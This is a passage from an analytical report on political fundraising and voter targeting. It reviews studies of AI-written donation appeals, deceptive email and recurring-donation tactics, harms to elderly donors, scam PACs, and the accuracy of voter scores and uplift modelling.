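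No trait helped or hurt all four of the top fundraisers. Empathetic language was associated with higher donations to Joe Biden but lower donations to Pete Buttigieg and Bernie Sanders. Direct solicitation was associated with higher donations to Biden and Elizabeth Warren but lower donations to Sanders. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated that small wording changes tailored to each candidate would raise donations by an average of 9%. If they are right, a campaign should give a language model its own past emails and results, because a general collection of successful appeals could steer the model toward wording that doesn't suit the candidate.

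The 9% is a projection, as nobody sent the reworded emails. It also comes from a regression that had only 33 days of emails from each candidate to estimate the effects of 14 traits. When the researchers compared only days within the same week, the estimates stayed similar but fewer were statistically significant.

News about a single candidate could also distort the results. On 16 June 2019, a police officer in South Bend, Indiana, where Buttigieg was mayor, shot and killed a Black resident. If Buttigieg's emails discussed death and the city more that week, and donations changed because of the news coverage, the change would appear in the regression as an effect of the wording. Language about mortality, vulnerability and particular places was among the traits associated with higher donations to Buttigieg.

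*Six Lessons for Political Fundraisers in 2026* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 charity donors by Bloomerang, a fundraising software company. The donors preferred an appeal that specified what a gift would pay for over a generic one by 88 percentage points. The survey measured stated preferences rather than actual gifts, but a campaign could consider the result worth testing in its next A/B test.

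### AI-written appeals against human ones

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) is the most direct test of AI-written donation appeals. It reports two online experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts on one page, each for a different cancer research charity, and could keep a $0.10 bonus or divide it among the charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three, but participants didn't know which were which. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public, who competed for $10 prizes for the posts that raised the most.

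The AI-written posts raised more in both experiments. On average, each received 14.2% of the bonus in the first, compared with 12.7% for a human-written post, and 13.3% compared with 10.5% in the second. These are relative gains of 12% and 27%, but amount to less than a third of a cent per post. The gap was wider in the second experiment, possibly because the members of the public wrote weaker appeals than the students did. It might shrink or disappear against professional fundraisers, whom the researchers didn't test.

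The AI-written posts used longer words, more positive emotion and more moral language than the human ones. The study can't show whether any of these differences caused the extra donations.

Caffier and colleagues also varied the personalisation. For each writer type, one post was generic, one addressed people of the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one addressed people with the opposite traits. In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts raised less. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and wrongly personalised posts 11.0%. In both experiments, participants rated the wrongly personalised AI posts as less persuasive than the generic ones.

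This suggests that campaigns should personalise appeals only where their records are reliable. Errors may matter less in practice than in the first experiment, because a campaign's database is more likely to be wrong about one thing than about everything. In the experiment, a wrongly personalised post was written for someone with the opposite politics and religiosity.

The size of the AI advantage in these experiments is not a reliable guide to results in campaign emails. Participants saw six posts side by side and had a fixed bonus to give from, so money given to one charity was unavailable to the others. The experiments therefore show which posts won a larger share, not whether AI would increase total giving. Participants were also giving away money the researchers had just provided, and 90% of them gave something in the first experiment, whereas perhaps one person in 1,000 gives in a campaign's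 email test. Recipients might also respond less well if they knew AI had written the appeal.

Trials at Wine Access, an online wine retailer, provide stronger evidence on how AI-written emails perform when people spend their own money. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three randomised trials of the company's twice-daily newsletter, each lasting two weeks and involving about 27,500 customers. Customers received newsletters written by the company's three staff writers, written by AI, or drafted by AI and edited by a person, or they received no newsletter, according to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*. Two trials used a model trained on five years of the company's best emails. The third used Anthropic's Claude with a simple prompt.

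Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that all three kinds of newsletter roughly doubled purchase rates compared with sending nothing, so sending the email mattered far more than who wrote it. Profits from AI and staff emails were generally indistinguishable, although projected annual profits were somewhat higher with Claude, at about $5.5 million compared with $5 million for the staff. Part of that gap came from cheaper writing. The three writers cost $375,000 a year. Using Claude alone would cut this by 83%, or about $311,000, and having a person edit Claude's drafts, as campaigns usually do, would cut it by 75%.

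An "indistinguishable" result doesn't rule out real differences. One of the trials, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*, was registered with a plan for 9,000 people per newsletter version. If 5% of them bought wine during the two weeks, the trial could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.9 percentage points, or 18% of sales. Wine is also an easier subject than politics, because the retailer gives the AI a list of facts about a bottle that the reader can buy, whereas a political appeal depends on the news and on trust in the candidate.

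*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports larger effects on attention in three randomised experiments with more than a million users of a video game company. Emails revised by AI increased open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%, though the typical gain was presumably smaller. The effects on longer-term customer retention varied.

### Judging vendors' claims

Some published claims are far larger than anything in these experiments. Banc (2026), in *AI fundraising hit 1,750% ROI in a Kentucky race*, says that a campaign raised $17.50 for every dollar it spent on AI-written emails. (Return on investment normally subtracts the cost, which would make it 1,650%.) The figure doesn't show how much the same list would have given in response to staff-written emails. M+R's *Email Messaging* (2025) found that charities raised an average of $2.63 per email subscriber in 2024. At that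 rate, a charity with 5,000 subscribers would raise about $13,150 a year. If it spent $750 on AI software, it could advertise $17.50 for every dollar spent even if the software brought in no extra gifts.

Banc also says that revenue per minute of staff time rose from $8.33 to $56.47. This is the same kind of measure as Tech for Campaigns' dollars per work hour. An 85% cut in writing time would produce the whole increase with no change in donations. Saving that much labour would matter a great deal to a candidate with one volunteer.

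Other claims compare one year with another. In BlueLena's *How AI Helped Local Newsrooms Save Time and Drive Results* (2025), the publisher of Evanston Now, a local news site, reports gaining roughly four times as many new subscriptions in December 2024, with an AI-assisted campaign, as in December 2023. The AI may have helped, but so may the presidential election, a better offer or a larger mailing list. Evanston Now could have isolated the AI's effect by sending its old style of appeal to a random half of its list.

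Small improvements are hard to prove, so a vendor whose product raises donations by 5% might be unable to show it. A vendor that claims to multiply donations should be able to prove it. If AI-written emails doubled the response rate from 0.10% to 0.20%, a test with 23,500 recipients per version would usually detect the difference, and a vendor with several clients could run that test in an afternoon.

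## Misleading appeals and the donors they harm

An A/B test that counts only immediate gifts can favor deceptive appeals, because a false deadline or offer gets people to give before they have thought about it. Suppose an honest appeal raises $2,500 and a version with an invented matching offer raises $3,000. The campaign would send the second. If the invented offer also made 190 more people unsubscribe, and each would have given $2.63 a year (the average M+R found for charities' email subscribers), the lost donations would cancel out the extra $500 within a year, and the campaign would probably never trace that loss to the email.

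Misleading appeals also do harm beyond the campaign. A donor who feels cheated may stop giving to any of the party's candidates, and relatives may discover months later that a parent's savings are gone.

### Tricks in the inbox

For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 election cycle. Their program signed up for mailing lists on campaign websites, using a different address for each, so they could see when one sender shared an address with another.

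Mathur and colleagues measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive people through how messages appear in an inbox, for example by formatting the sender's name so that an email looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, pressure readers or exploit their curiosity without directly deceiving them. The median active sender used the deceptive tactics 5% of the time and the other three 37% of the time. These percentages don't count false claims in the body of an email, such as invented matching offers. The study also did not measure how much money the tactics raised.

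By receiving emails at different US locations, the researchers also found that senders were using A/B tests to refine these tactics. Some senders shared addresses in violation of their own privacy policies. Sharing makes the problem worse for susceptible people, because responding to one misleading appeal can put them on many other lists.

### Recurring donations by default

A donation page can also mislead people after they have decided to give. In the summer of 2020, several Republican campaigns' pages had a pre-ticked box that repeated a gift every month unless the donor unticked it. *Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 large campaigns, eight of which changed the box to repeat gifts every week. The eight switched at different times that autumn, so the researchers could compare changes in giving at campaigns that had switched with changes at those that had not.

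The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the switch to 10.1% in the week after. Posner and colleagues estimate that the weekly box raised an extra $43.5 million by election day, about 11% of everything the eight campaigns received after switching. The box had the largest effect on small donors and on people who had never started a weekly series.

The box also led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds. Refunds of weekly gifts rose while refunds of other gifts did not, which suggests that some donors had signed up by accident. But the refunds came to only 7% of the extra money the box raised, so a campaign that subtracted them would still have judged it a success. Either most donors accepted the weekly charges, or many never noticed them or never asked for their money back.

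The Trump campaign and the Republican National Committee issued more than 530,000 refunds worth over $64 million, according to New York Times figures cited in Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Gift That Keeps on Giving*. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) unanimously recommended that Congress ban pre-ticked recurring donations. A Senate bill to ban them died in committee, and campaigns in both parties were still using them in 2024, according to Wolf's *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising*.

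### Losses among older donors

CNN's 2024 investigation, *How elderly dementia patients are unwittingly fueling political campaigns*, began when reporters noticed people in their 80s and 90s repeatedly making small donations. They contacted more than 300 of the country's top elderly small-dollar donors and their relatives, and gathered dozens of accounts of unintended giving. One 81-year-old believed he was texting with Donald Trump. According to The Independent's report on the investigation, an 80-year-old man later diagnosed with dementia had given nearly $500,000 over two years. His son recovered just over $150,000, according to Raw Story's *GOP donation texts got 80-year-old dementia patient to blow entire life savings*.

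Trump received about $400,000 from the vulnerable donors CNN identified. On the Democratic side, the Progressive Turnout Project and an affiliate received the most, about $150,000. The Federal Trade Commission had received more than 800 complaints about Republican fundraising since 2022, nearly seven times as many as about Democratic fundraising. CNN sought out the biggest elderly donors, so its cases show how severe the losses can be but not how common they are. Complaint counts probably miss many cases, because some families never find out and committed supporters may not want to report their own party.

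Bonica (2026), in *Hook and Squeeze*, examined Democratic fundraising using more than 300 million federal donations made from 2017 to 2025, which he matched to a voter file to estimate donors' ages. He identified 145 "spam PACs", groups that raise small gifts through high-volume, high-pressure appeals and spend a disproportionate share of the money on more fundraising. They had raised $1.4 billion since 2017. Almost half of that, roughly $5,000 per person, came from about 138,000 people who had each given to these groups at least 100 times and whose average age was 75. One 85-year-old retiree in Oxford, Ohio, had given more than $648,000 to Democratic causes in over 7,800 donations.

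Part of this age pattern reflects Bonica's method, which used a high share of donors aged 65 and over as one criterion for classifying a group as a spam PAC. Lawyers for Mothership Strategies, a fundraising firm he investigated, argued that older Americans are naturally more politically engaged and better able to give. That explains some of the gap, but the median donor to candidates in 2020 was 59. Donation records also can't show whether a frequent donor understood what they were doing. The New York Times and The Bulwark both fact-checked the article but did not run it, and Bonica then published it himself.

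Candidates were not part of the spam PAC classification, so their figures don't have that circularity. About 20% of Democratic congressional candidates hired the high-volume firms that spam PACs use. Those candidates raised $570 million from the 138,000 frequent donors, while the other 80% raised $37 million. Well-known candidates may be more likely to hire such firms and would have raised more anyway, but a gap this large helps explain why candidates are reluctant to give up the tactics.

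### Scam PACs and a model that detects them

A scam PAC raises money in the name of a candidate or cause and uses it mainly to enrich the people who run it. *Lemons in the Political Marketplace* (Li, 2021), a preliminary draft, describes an alleged example, the Tea Party Leadership Fund. It spent about 86% of the $6.7 million it raised on consulting firms that helped it raise money, including one that its treasurer owned. PACs that news outlets had accused of being scams raised more than $57 million in the 2018 cycle, enough to fund 74 average House campaigns. The law does not clearly define a scam PAC, and operators often defend high fundraising costs as necessary to build a new organisation.

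Li tried to detect scam PACs from public records, starting with 46 PACs that news outlets and watchdog groups had accused of being scams and 3,779 others not controlled by a candidate, party, company or union. Li dropped very small PACs and those with missing data, leaving 44 alleged scam PACs and 997 others. The model used data on how each PAC raised and spent money, who its larger donors were, and which treasurers and vendors it used. The most informative input was the share of money from donors who gave enough that the PAC had to name them. This share averaged 27% for the alleged scam PACs and 78% for the others.

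Li trained a random forest on three-quarters of the PACs. This type of model builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their answers. Among the remaining 260 PACs, it caught 7 of the 11 alleged scam PACs and flagged 2 of the other 249. One of those two had been accused in a news report that Li had not yet added to the data.

The model was right about 98% of the time, but a model that never flagged anything would have been right 96% of the time. A more useful measure is how often the model scores a randomly chosen scam PAC above a randomly chosen other PAC, which was 89.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There were only 11 scam PACs to find, so the share it catches is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 31% to 89%).

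The model was trained on groups that journalists had exposed, so it may miss operators who have avoided press attention. The exposed groups with a clear partisan leaning were overwhelmingly conservative, so the model might do worse on Democratic groups. It also relies on spending reports, which a new PAC files only after its first donors have given money.

### The role of AI

A/B testing and shared lists were enough to spread these tactics without generative AI. The emails that Mathur and colleagues studied and the weekly donation boxes date from 2020, before ChatGPT. No published experiment appears to have compared how often AI-written and staff-written appeals mislead donors. AI could make the problem worse by producing more versions to test, because a campaign that judges appeals only by immediate gifts has more chances to select a deceptive one when it tests more versions.

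Donation pages already use software that predicts what donors will agree to. WinRed (2025) offers donation buttons that adjust to each person's giving history, and claims they increase the average gift by 40%. ActBlue's *Turn your donors into sustainers with recurring upsells!* (2026) describes a pop-up that can use a "conversion-focused algorithm" to suggest a smaller monthly amount after a one-time gift. Neither description gives evidence on how many donors later regret these gifts or seek refunds.

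Automated ad delivery may also help concentrate appeals on older people. Bonica found that people aged 65 and over received 70% to 85% of the impressions from the largest spam PACs' fundraising ads on Meta's platforms, although they make up 14% of its adult US users. Meta uses machine learning to show ads to people who are likely to respond, which could produce this skew even if no advertiser chose an age range. Deliberate targeting could also produce the same figures.

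### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, ActBlue announced stricter rules for groups that use its platform. Its *Account Use Policy* (2026) bars them from impersonating candidates, inventing voting records or memberships that are about to expire, and promoting matching offers they cannot document. They also can't use one small donor's $25 to "match" another's. ActBlue's *Pre-set Recurring Form Policy and Approval Process* still allows pre-set recurring donations, but a group needs approval and must explicitly ask for a recurring gift just before the donor clicks the link.

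ActBlue had permanently removed 16 groups by November 2025, according to *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement*. *Protecting the Movement* (2026) reports another 27 removals by the end of March, and *Reinforcing Trust* (2026) reports 7 more by the summer. ActBlue also reported that groups created 92% fewer matching-offer forms in the two weeks after the 2025 election than the average for previous cycles. That figure covers only new forms on ActBlue's platform, so it doesn't show how many emails and texts still made such offers.

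In October 2025, the DNC sent a cease-and-desist letter to National Democrats, a super PAC that had raised over $500,000 and spent less than $10,000 on a single candidate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). ActBlue had removed the group days earlier.

But the party's own committees kept using pressure tactics. *The Democrats Won't Stop Spamming* (Shaw, 2025) quotes an email that the Democrats' Senate campaign committee sent that same month, warning of a midnight deadline to update a "membership". Bonica found that donations to spam PACs in the four months after ActBlue's crackdown were 33% higher than in the same months of 2023. The crackdown clearly did not stop this kind of fundraising, though donations might have risen even more without it.

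Fundraisers have a commercial reason to change. Nisha Desai, a Democratic fundraiser, told Campaigns & Elections that her firm's results improved when it moved from "sugar-rush programs" to explaining what donations pay for, but she gave no figures. In 2025, EMILY's List, a Democratic-aligned PAC, began a trial that offered fewer appeals to people who gave at least $15 a month, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026*. Its chief digital officer said small donors "needed a big-time break". Bonica estimates that 8 cents of every Democratic campaign dollar went to fundraising in 2008, and more than 50 cents in 2024. Donor fatigue could explain part of that increase, but so could more campaigns competing for the same donors.

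Government action has mostly concerned matters other than misleading appeals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Investigates Unlawful Straw Donor and Foreign Contributions* (2025) announced an investigation into donors' identities, and a Texas lawsuit against ActBlue, reported by Courthouse News, is about gift cards. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission asked Google why Gmail was blocking Republican emails. Experts cited in Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) attributed the blocking to WinRed's more spam-like sending methods. Michigan did act against outright fraud, obtaining a court order that required a man to shut down fake party donation websites, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Secures Order*.

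### How an outsider can spot a harmful programme

FEC filings list refunds, so anyone can compare them with donations. The 16 campaigns in Posner and colleagues' study refunded $63.1 million of the $730.7 million they received, or 8.6%. Some refunds are routine, such as those for gifts above the legal limit. If a campaign refunds recurring gifts at a higher rate than one-time gifts, that is stronger evidence that donors did not mean to sign up for recurring gifts.

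Formal disputes with banks are a less reliable sign, and outsiders usually can't see them. Trump defended his 2020 fundraising by saying donors had disputed less than 1% of donations. But Snopes' *Did the Trump Campaign Have To Issue Refunds for Recurring Donations?* notes that WinRed typically granted refunds to avoid costlier disputes. The dispute rate could therefore stay low even if many donors were unhappy.

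Researchers can estimate donors' ages by matching their names and addresses to a voter file. A simpler check is to calculate the share of named donors who list themselves as retired. That share was 53% for the alleged scam PACs in Li's data and 39% for comparable conservative PACs. Political donors are older than average anyway, so an old donor base is more worrying when the same people give dozens or hundreds of times.

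The most direct check is the share of money a group spends on fundraising, but that share depends on how the group labels its spending. The alleged scam PACs in Li's data devoted 43% of their spending to fundraising, compared with 11% for the others. Bonica estimates that a network of PACs connected to the Progressive Turnout Project spent $249 million on fundraising, or 64 cents of every dollar it raised. The group's lawyers put the figure at $177 million, or about 45 cents. Most of the difference was $48 million in Facebook ads. The group had classified them as "digital organizing", but according to Bonica almost all of them were appeals for money.

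## Deciding which voters to contact

Campaigns spend much of what they raise on contacting voters, to get supporters to the polls or to change people's minds. They gain no votes by reminding supporters who never miss an election, or by persuading people who then stay home. Support and turnout scores help campaigns avoid both mistakes. Some campaigns also run experiments to estimate which voters will respond to being contacted.

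### How campaigns make the scores

Support scores start with a poll. The campaign or vendor adds each respondent's answer to their row in the voter file. Suppose 3,000 people respond, including 200 registered Democrats under 40 who live in heavily Democratic precincts. If 176 of those 200 favour the candidate, everyone else in the state who fits that description gets a score of about 88. A real model weighs many columns, so it can also score people who don't closely resemble anyone in the sample.

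Turnout scores don't require a poll, because election offices record who voted. To predict turnout in 2026, a modeller could take the voter file as it stood before the 2022 midterms, train a model to predict who voted that year, and apply it to the current file.

Past voting is the most useful input for a turnout score. Campaigns used to count how many of the last four general elections a person had voted in. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) reports that a model using the full record, often more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in turnout. Income and education add nothing once a model includes past turnout. Nickerson, who had directed experiments for Obama's 2012 campaign, and Rogers thought that many claims about purchased data were overblown. Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases is expensive and covers few people,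 and the most valuable data campaigns buy is usually a current phone number.

Support scores draw on party registration, local election results, census data, and what people reveal to the campaign by donating, volunteering or talking to a canvasser. About half of US adults live in states that don't register voters by party. In those states, the Democratic vendor TargetSmart predicts each voter's party with a model trained on survey data and labels the result "Modeled", according to TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data*.

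A support score of 50 means that about half the people with that score favour the candidate, not that they are undecided. Many may have firm views that the voter file doesn't show, so a campaign that aims its arguments at everyone with a middling score could spend much of its money on people who have already made up their minds.

### How accurate the scores are

The Pew Research Center tested five commercial voter files against its own survey panel in *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018). Vendors looked up nearly 4,000 panel members who had taken a survey just after the 2016 election, and the researchers compared the files with what those members had said about themselves.

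On average, the files had the right party for 67% of the people they matched, compared with about half for a coin toss. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 76%. The most accurate file identified 85% of Democrats but only 70% of Republicans. Democrats are easier to identify partly because a large majority of Black Americans lean Democratic.

The turnout scores worked well for describing the electorate as a whole. Weighting the panel by these scores cut Hillary Clinton's lead from 7 points to 3 or 4, close to her actual margin of 2. The scores were less reliable for the people rated least likely to vote. In one file, the lowest-scoring quarter had an average predicted turnout of 27%, but 68% voted. The panel may explain part of that gap, because people who agree to take regular surveys are more engaged than average, and the surveys may encourage them to vote. But another vendor predicted 51% for its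 lowest quarter, and 47% voted, so the panel probably doesn't explain the whole error.

Other columns varied widely in quality. The files had the right race or ethnicity for 93% of white panel members, 72% of Hispanic members and 67% of Black members. Education was wrong or missing 48% of the time and income 63% of the time. These results are a decade old, and vendors may have improved their files since.

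### What a turnout contact is worth

A campaign that gets more people to vote also gets some of its opponent's supporters to vote. Let s be the probability that a person will support the candidate if they vote. Each extra voter adds s votes for the candidate and 1 − s votes for the opponent, on average, so the value of a contact is

net votes = uplift in turnout × (2s − 1)

A 1-point uplift is therefore worth 0.8 points at s = 0.9 but only 0.1 points at s = 0.55. The table shows what this means for 10,000 contacts that cost $2 each and raise turnout by 1 point:

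| Support (s) | Extra votes for | Extra votes against | Net votes | Cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 80 | $250 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25 | 50 | $400 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 45 | 10 | $2,000 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 60 | −20 | n/a |

The formula assumes that contact has the same effect on supporters and opponents, which is more plausible for a neutral reminder than for an attack on one candidate. It also depends on accurate scores. If a campaign believes 90% of a group supports its candidate but the true figure is 67%, the 1-point uplift is worth 0.34 points instead of 0.8.

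Bringing one more supporter to the polls improves a candidate's margin by one vote, while persuading someone who is sure to vote to switch from the opponent improves it by two. Campaigns therefore tend to send reminders to supporters with low or middling turnout scores, and arguments to likely voters with middling support scores.

Records from Ohio show campaigns adopting this approach. Nickerson and Rogers describe data from Catalist, a Democratic vendor, on tens of millions of voter contacts by its clients. In 2004 the clients mostly contacted likely Democrats, including many who were almost certain to vote and many who almost certainly wouldn't. By 2008 they were concentrating on Democrats with low turnout scores and on likely voters in the political middle. In 2012 they also avoided people with the lowest turnout scores.

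The gains from better targeting are modest. Nickerson and Rogers estimated that using individual scores in Florida in 2012, instead of a combination of canvassing and sweeps through friendly precincts, would have gained Obama about 8,500 votes, or 11% of his margin there. The estimate assumes that a contact raised turnout by 1 point, but a 2016 canvass in North Carolina raised it by nearly 2 points, according to Pacific Standard's *Political Campaigns Persuade Few—If Any—Voters*. Entire campaigns can raise turnout much more than a single contact. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2015) compared places that shared a media market but lay in different states, and estimated that the 2012 presidential campaigns together raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the most heavily targeted states.

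### Uplift modelling

A turnout score of 40% doesn't show whether a text message would raise a person's chance of voting to 42% or leave it unchanged. To estimate that, a campaign can take a random sample of the voters on its list, text a random half of them, and keep the other half as a control group. After the election, it looks up who voted. The modeller fits one turnout model to the texted half and another to the control group, then runs everyone on the list through both. If the models give a 23-year-old woman a 46% chance of voting with a text and a 43% chance without one, her uplift score is 3 points. The campaign can then text the people with the highest uplift scores.

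Suppose a campaign spends $2 each to contact 10,000 firm supporters. If contact raises their turnout by 0.3 percentage points, the campaign gains 30 votes at $667 each. If it can instead find 10,000 supporters whose turnout would rise by 1.0 percentage point, it gains 100 votes at $200 each.

To measure persuasion, the campaign has to poll both halves of the sample. It can do this within days, in time to use the results in the same race. A turnout test ends on election day, so its results can only help in a later election, when the candidates and the public mood may be different.

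Nickerson and Rogers illustrated the potential gains from targeting with a hypothetical state of 8.5 million voters, about the size of Florida's electorate. They assumed that a persuasive message would work on 2% of voters on average, a rate they described as high for real campaigns. They also assumed, for illustration, that the most responsive fifth of voters were three times as responsive as the average voter. Contacting only that fifth would gain 102,000 votes, compared with 34,000 from contacting a random fifth.

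### Why uplift is hard to predict

Nobody can observe how the same person would act both with and without a text, so a modeller can only compare groups, and the differences between groups are usually small. Suppose the campaign in the $2 example doesn't know which of two groups has the uplift of 1.0 point and which has 0.3. It tests 10,000 people from each group, contacting half. If turnout is around 50%, each estimate will typically be off by about 1 point by chance, which is more than the 0.7-point gap between the groups. The campaign would rank the wrong group first about 31% of the time.

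At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a campaign needs about 78,000 people to detect an average uplift of 1 point. It needs about 314,000, four times as many, to detect that the uplift is 1 point higher in one half of the list than in the other. Searching many subgroups also makes false positives likely. If the uplift is the same for everyone, a modeller who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

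In *Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Randomized Experiments*, Imai and Strauss (2011) reduced this risk by fitting their models to one part of the data and testing them on another. They applied the method to three experiments from 2006 and got very different results.

In the first, a random half of about 8,000 newly registered people received a text message the day before the election, which raised turnout by 3 points on average. According to the model, people aged 20 to 24 responded more than average, while 18- and 19-year-olds hardly responded. If a campaign could text only a tenth of the list, selecting people with the model would have raised turnout more than three times as much as selecting them at random. But that tenth is only about 800 people, and the estimated effect among them has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so chance could explain much of the model's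 apparent advantage.

Targeting barely helped in the second experiment, which was far larger and involved more than 300,000 people before a Michigan primary. One postcard, which listed the voting records of the recipient and their neighbours, raised turnout from 30% to 38%. When Imai and Strauss fitted a model to 20,000 people and tested it on another 125,000, choosing recipients by age, sex, household size and past voting was hardly better than sending the same postcard at random. The campaign would have gained far more from choosing the right postcard than from targeting, though richer data might have revealed bigger differences between recipients.

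In the third experiment, a liberal group canvassed for two Democratic candidates for the Pennsylvania legislature. The canvass appeared to reduce the Democrats' margin by 6 points, but the standard error was 4 points, so this could have been chance. If the effect was real, the group's endorsement may have put Republicans off. For a campaign trying to help the Democrats, the model recommended contacting very few people. The model relied partly on survey answers about party and abortion, which campaigns don't have for most voters.

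General election campaigns usually fail to persuade voters on average. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined earlier field experiments with nine new ones and found an average effect of zero. That average can hide gains among some voters and losses among others, in which case uplift modelling could be very valuable. Kalla and Broockman described an example in Good Authority, a political science publication. In 2016, Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation, used experiments to find voters who responded well to its message, then concentrated on them and stopped talking to people who reacted badly. Kalla and Broockman estimated that this gained many thousands of votes. In one US Senate race, the targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations, according to *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty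 of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017).

Working America's results are the best evidence that uplift targeting can work in a real campaign. The group also ran follow-up studies to check them, which is much more convincing than a subgroup difference from a single test. But Kalla and Broockman call such successes rare and say they depend on an unusually heavy investment in finding persuadable voters and on a candidate with unusually unpopular positions. A campaign that can't afford a large test is probably better off using a method that works on average to reach supporters who might not vote.

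### An advertising experiment with two million voters

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested an entire advertising campaign rather than a single letter or phone call, which critics of field experiments often say is too small a dose to have much effect. In 2020 the progressive group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Trump and for Biden. The ads ran on Facebook, Instagram and the ad network Outbrain in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

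Before the campaign began, Acronym randomly selected about 2.5 million of the five states' 31 million registered voters to see none of its ads. It then targeted people with Trump support scores between 30 and 70 and turnout scores between 20 and 80. From July it narrowed the audience to people who probably followed politics less closely or were less likely to have a degree. Voters whom the platforms could identify saw its ads an average of 754 times.

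The researchers looked up whether 1,999,282 people in the two groups had voted. On average, the ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden (Trump support scores of 30 to 40) and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump (scores of 60 to 70), and both changes would have helped Biden.

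The evidence for these opposite movements is fairly weak. The 0.7-point gap between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1.4 points. The fall among Trump leaners, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but those data were missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to support scores after seeing early-voting data, though before seeing final turnout. The gap was larger in early voting, at 1.0 point, but they had not planned that comparison.

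Even if the effects were real, they were expensive. If 65% of the Biden leaners who turned out voted for Biden, a 0.4-point uplift would gain about 12 net votes per 10,000 people under the net-vote formula. Acronym spent about $2.68 per person targeted, so each net vote would cost roughly $2,200. This estimate leaves out anyone who switched candidates because of the ads, since the study could not measure switching.

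Facebook matched only 60% of the targeted voters to an account, so the effects on people who saw the ads were probably somewhat larger. The results also exclude everyone over 55, because Acronym had not kept a complete list of the people it assigned to see the ads. Older voters might have responded differently. But Aggarwal and colleagues expected any larger effects elsewhere to be around one percentage point, not three or five.

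### Missing voters and wrong guesses

Campaigns can't score people who are missing from their files. In the Pew test, each vendor found between 50% and 79% of panel members, and all five together missed 9%. They missed 18% of members under 30 but only 2% of those 65 and over, 23% of Hispanic members but 4% of white members, and 14% of members with family incomes below $30,000 but 4% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more. Unregistered people were especially hard to find, so campaigns that want to register new voters have the least information about the people they need to reach.

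Only 14% of panel members who had moved in the past year appeared in all five files. Even for people who are in the files, past votes can disappear when they move or change their names. National turnout was almost the same in 2012 and 2016, but the files showed turnout among panel members as 3 to 9 points lower in 2012. A regular voter who has moved to another state can therefore look like someone who seldom votes. Campaigns that skip people with low turnout scores may never contact such a voter, which adds to existing inequalities in whom campaigns talk to.

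Igielnik and colleagues found that vendors handled uncertain matches differently. Some accepted only near-certain matches, which left them with an older and more politically engaged group. Others matched more people but were at greater risk of attaching the wrong person's record. A high match rate therefore doesn't prove that a vendor's file is better, and a campaign comparing vendors should check a sample of matches against people whose details it already knows.

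A campaign that guesses voters' party wrong can mobilise its opponent's supporters. If it guesses their identity wrong, it can lose votes it already had, especially when the message is aimed at a particular group. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) reviews several experiments on this problem. Hersh and Schaffner found that appeals to groups such as born-again Christians or Latinos did little to persuade members of those groups and significantly reduced support among other people. Flores and Coppock compared identical ads in Spanish and English, and found that the Spanish version increased support for candidates among bilingual people but reduced it among people who spoke only English. A campaign that sends Spanish-language ads to everyone its vendor labels Hispanic could therefore offset some of its gains, even when the label is right, because many Hispanic Americans speak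 only English.

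## Tailoring messages to voters and testing them

After deciding whom to contact, a campaign has to decide what to show them. It can choose or write a different message for each kind of voter, or it can test many messages and show everyone the winner. Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose ad A raises support for a candidate by 4 points among older voters and 2 points among younger ones, while ad B raises it by 1 point among older voters and 3 points among younger ones. If the two groups are the same size, showing everyone ad A raises support by an average of 3 points, compared with 2 points for ad B. Showing A to older voters and B to younger ones raises it by an average of 3.5 points.

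Coppock, Hill and Vavreck concluded from 59 experiments, published in 2020, that presidential campaign ads have small effects that vary little between ads or between viewers. If they are right, a campaign can gain little from testing ads or tailoring them to voters. Later experiments found larger potential gains, most of them from testing.

### Choosing an ad for each voter

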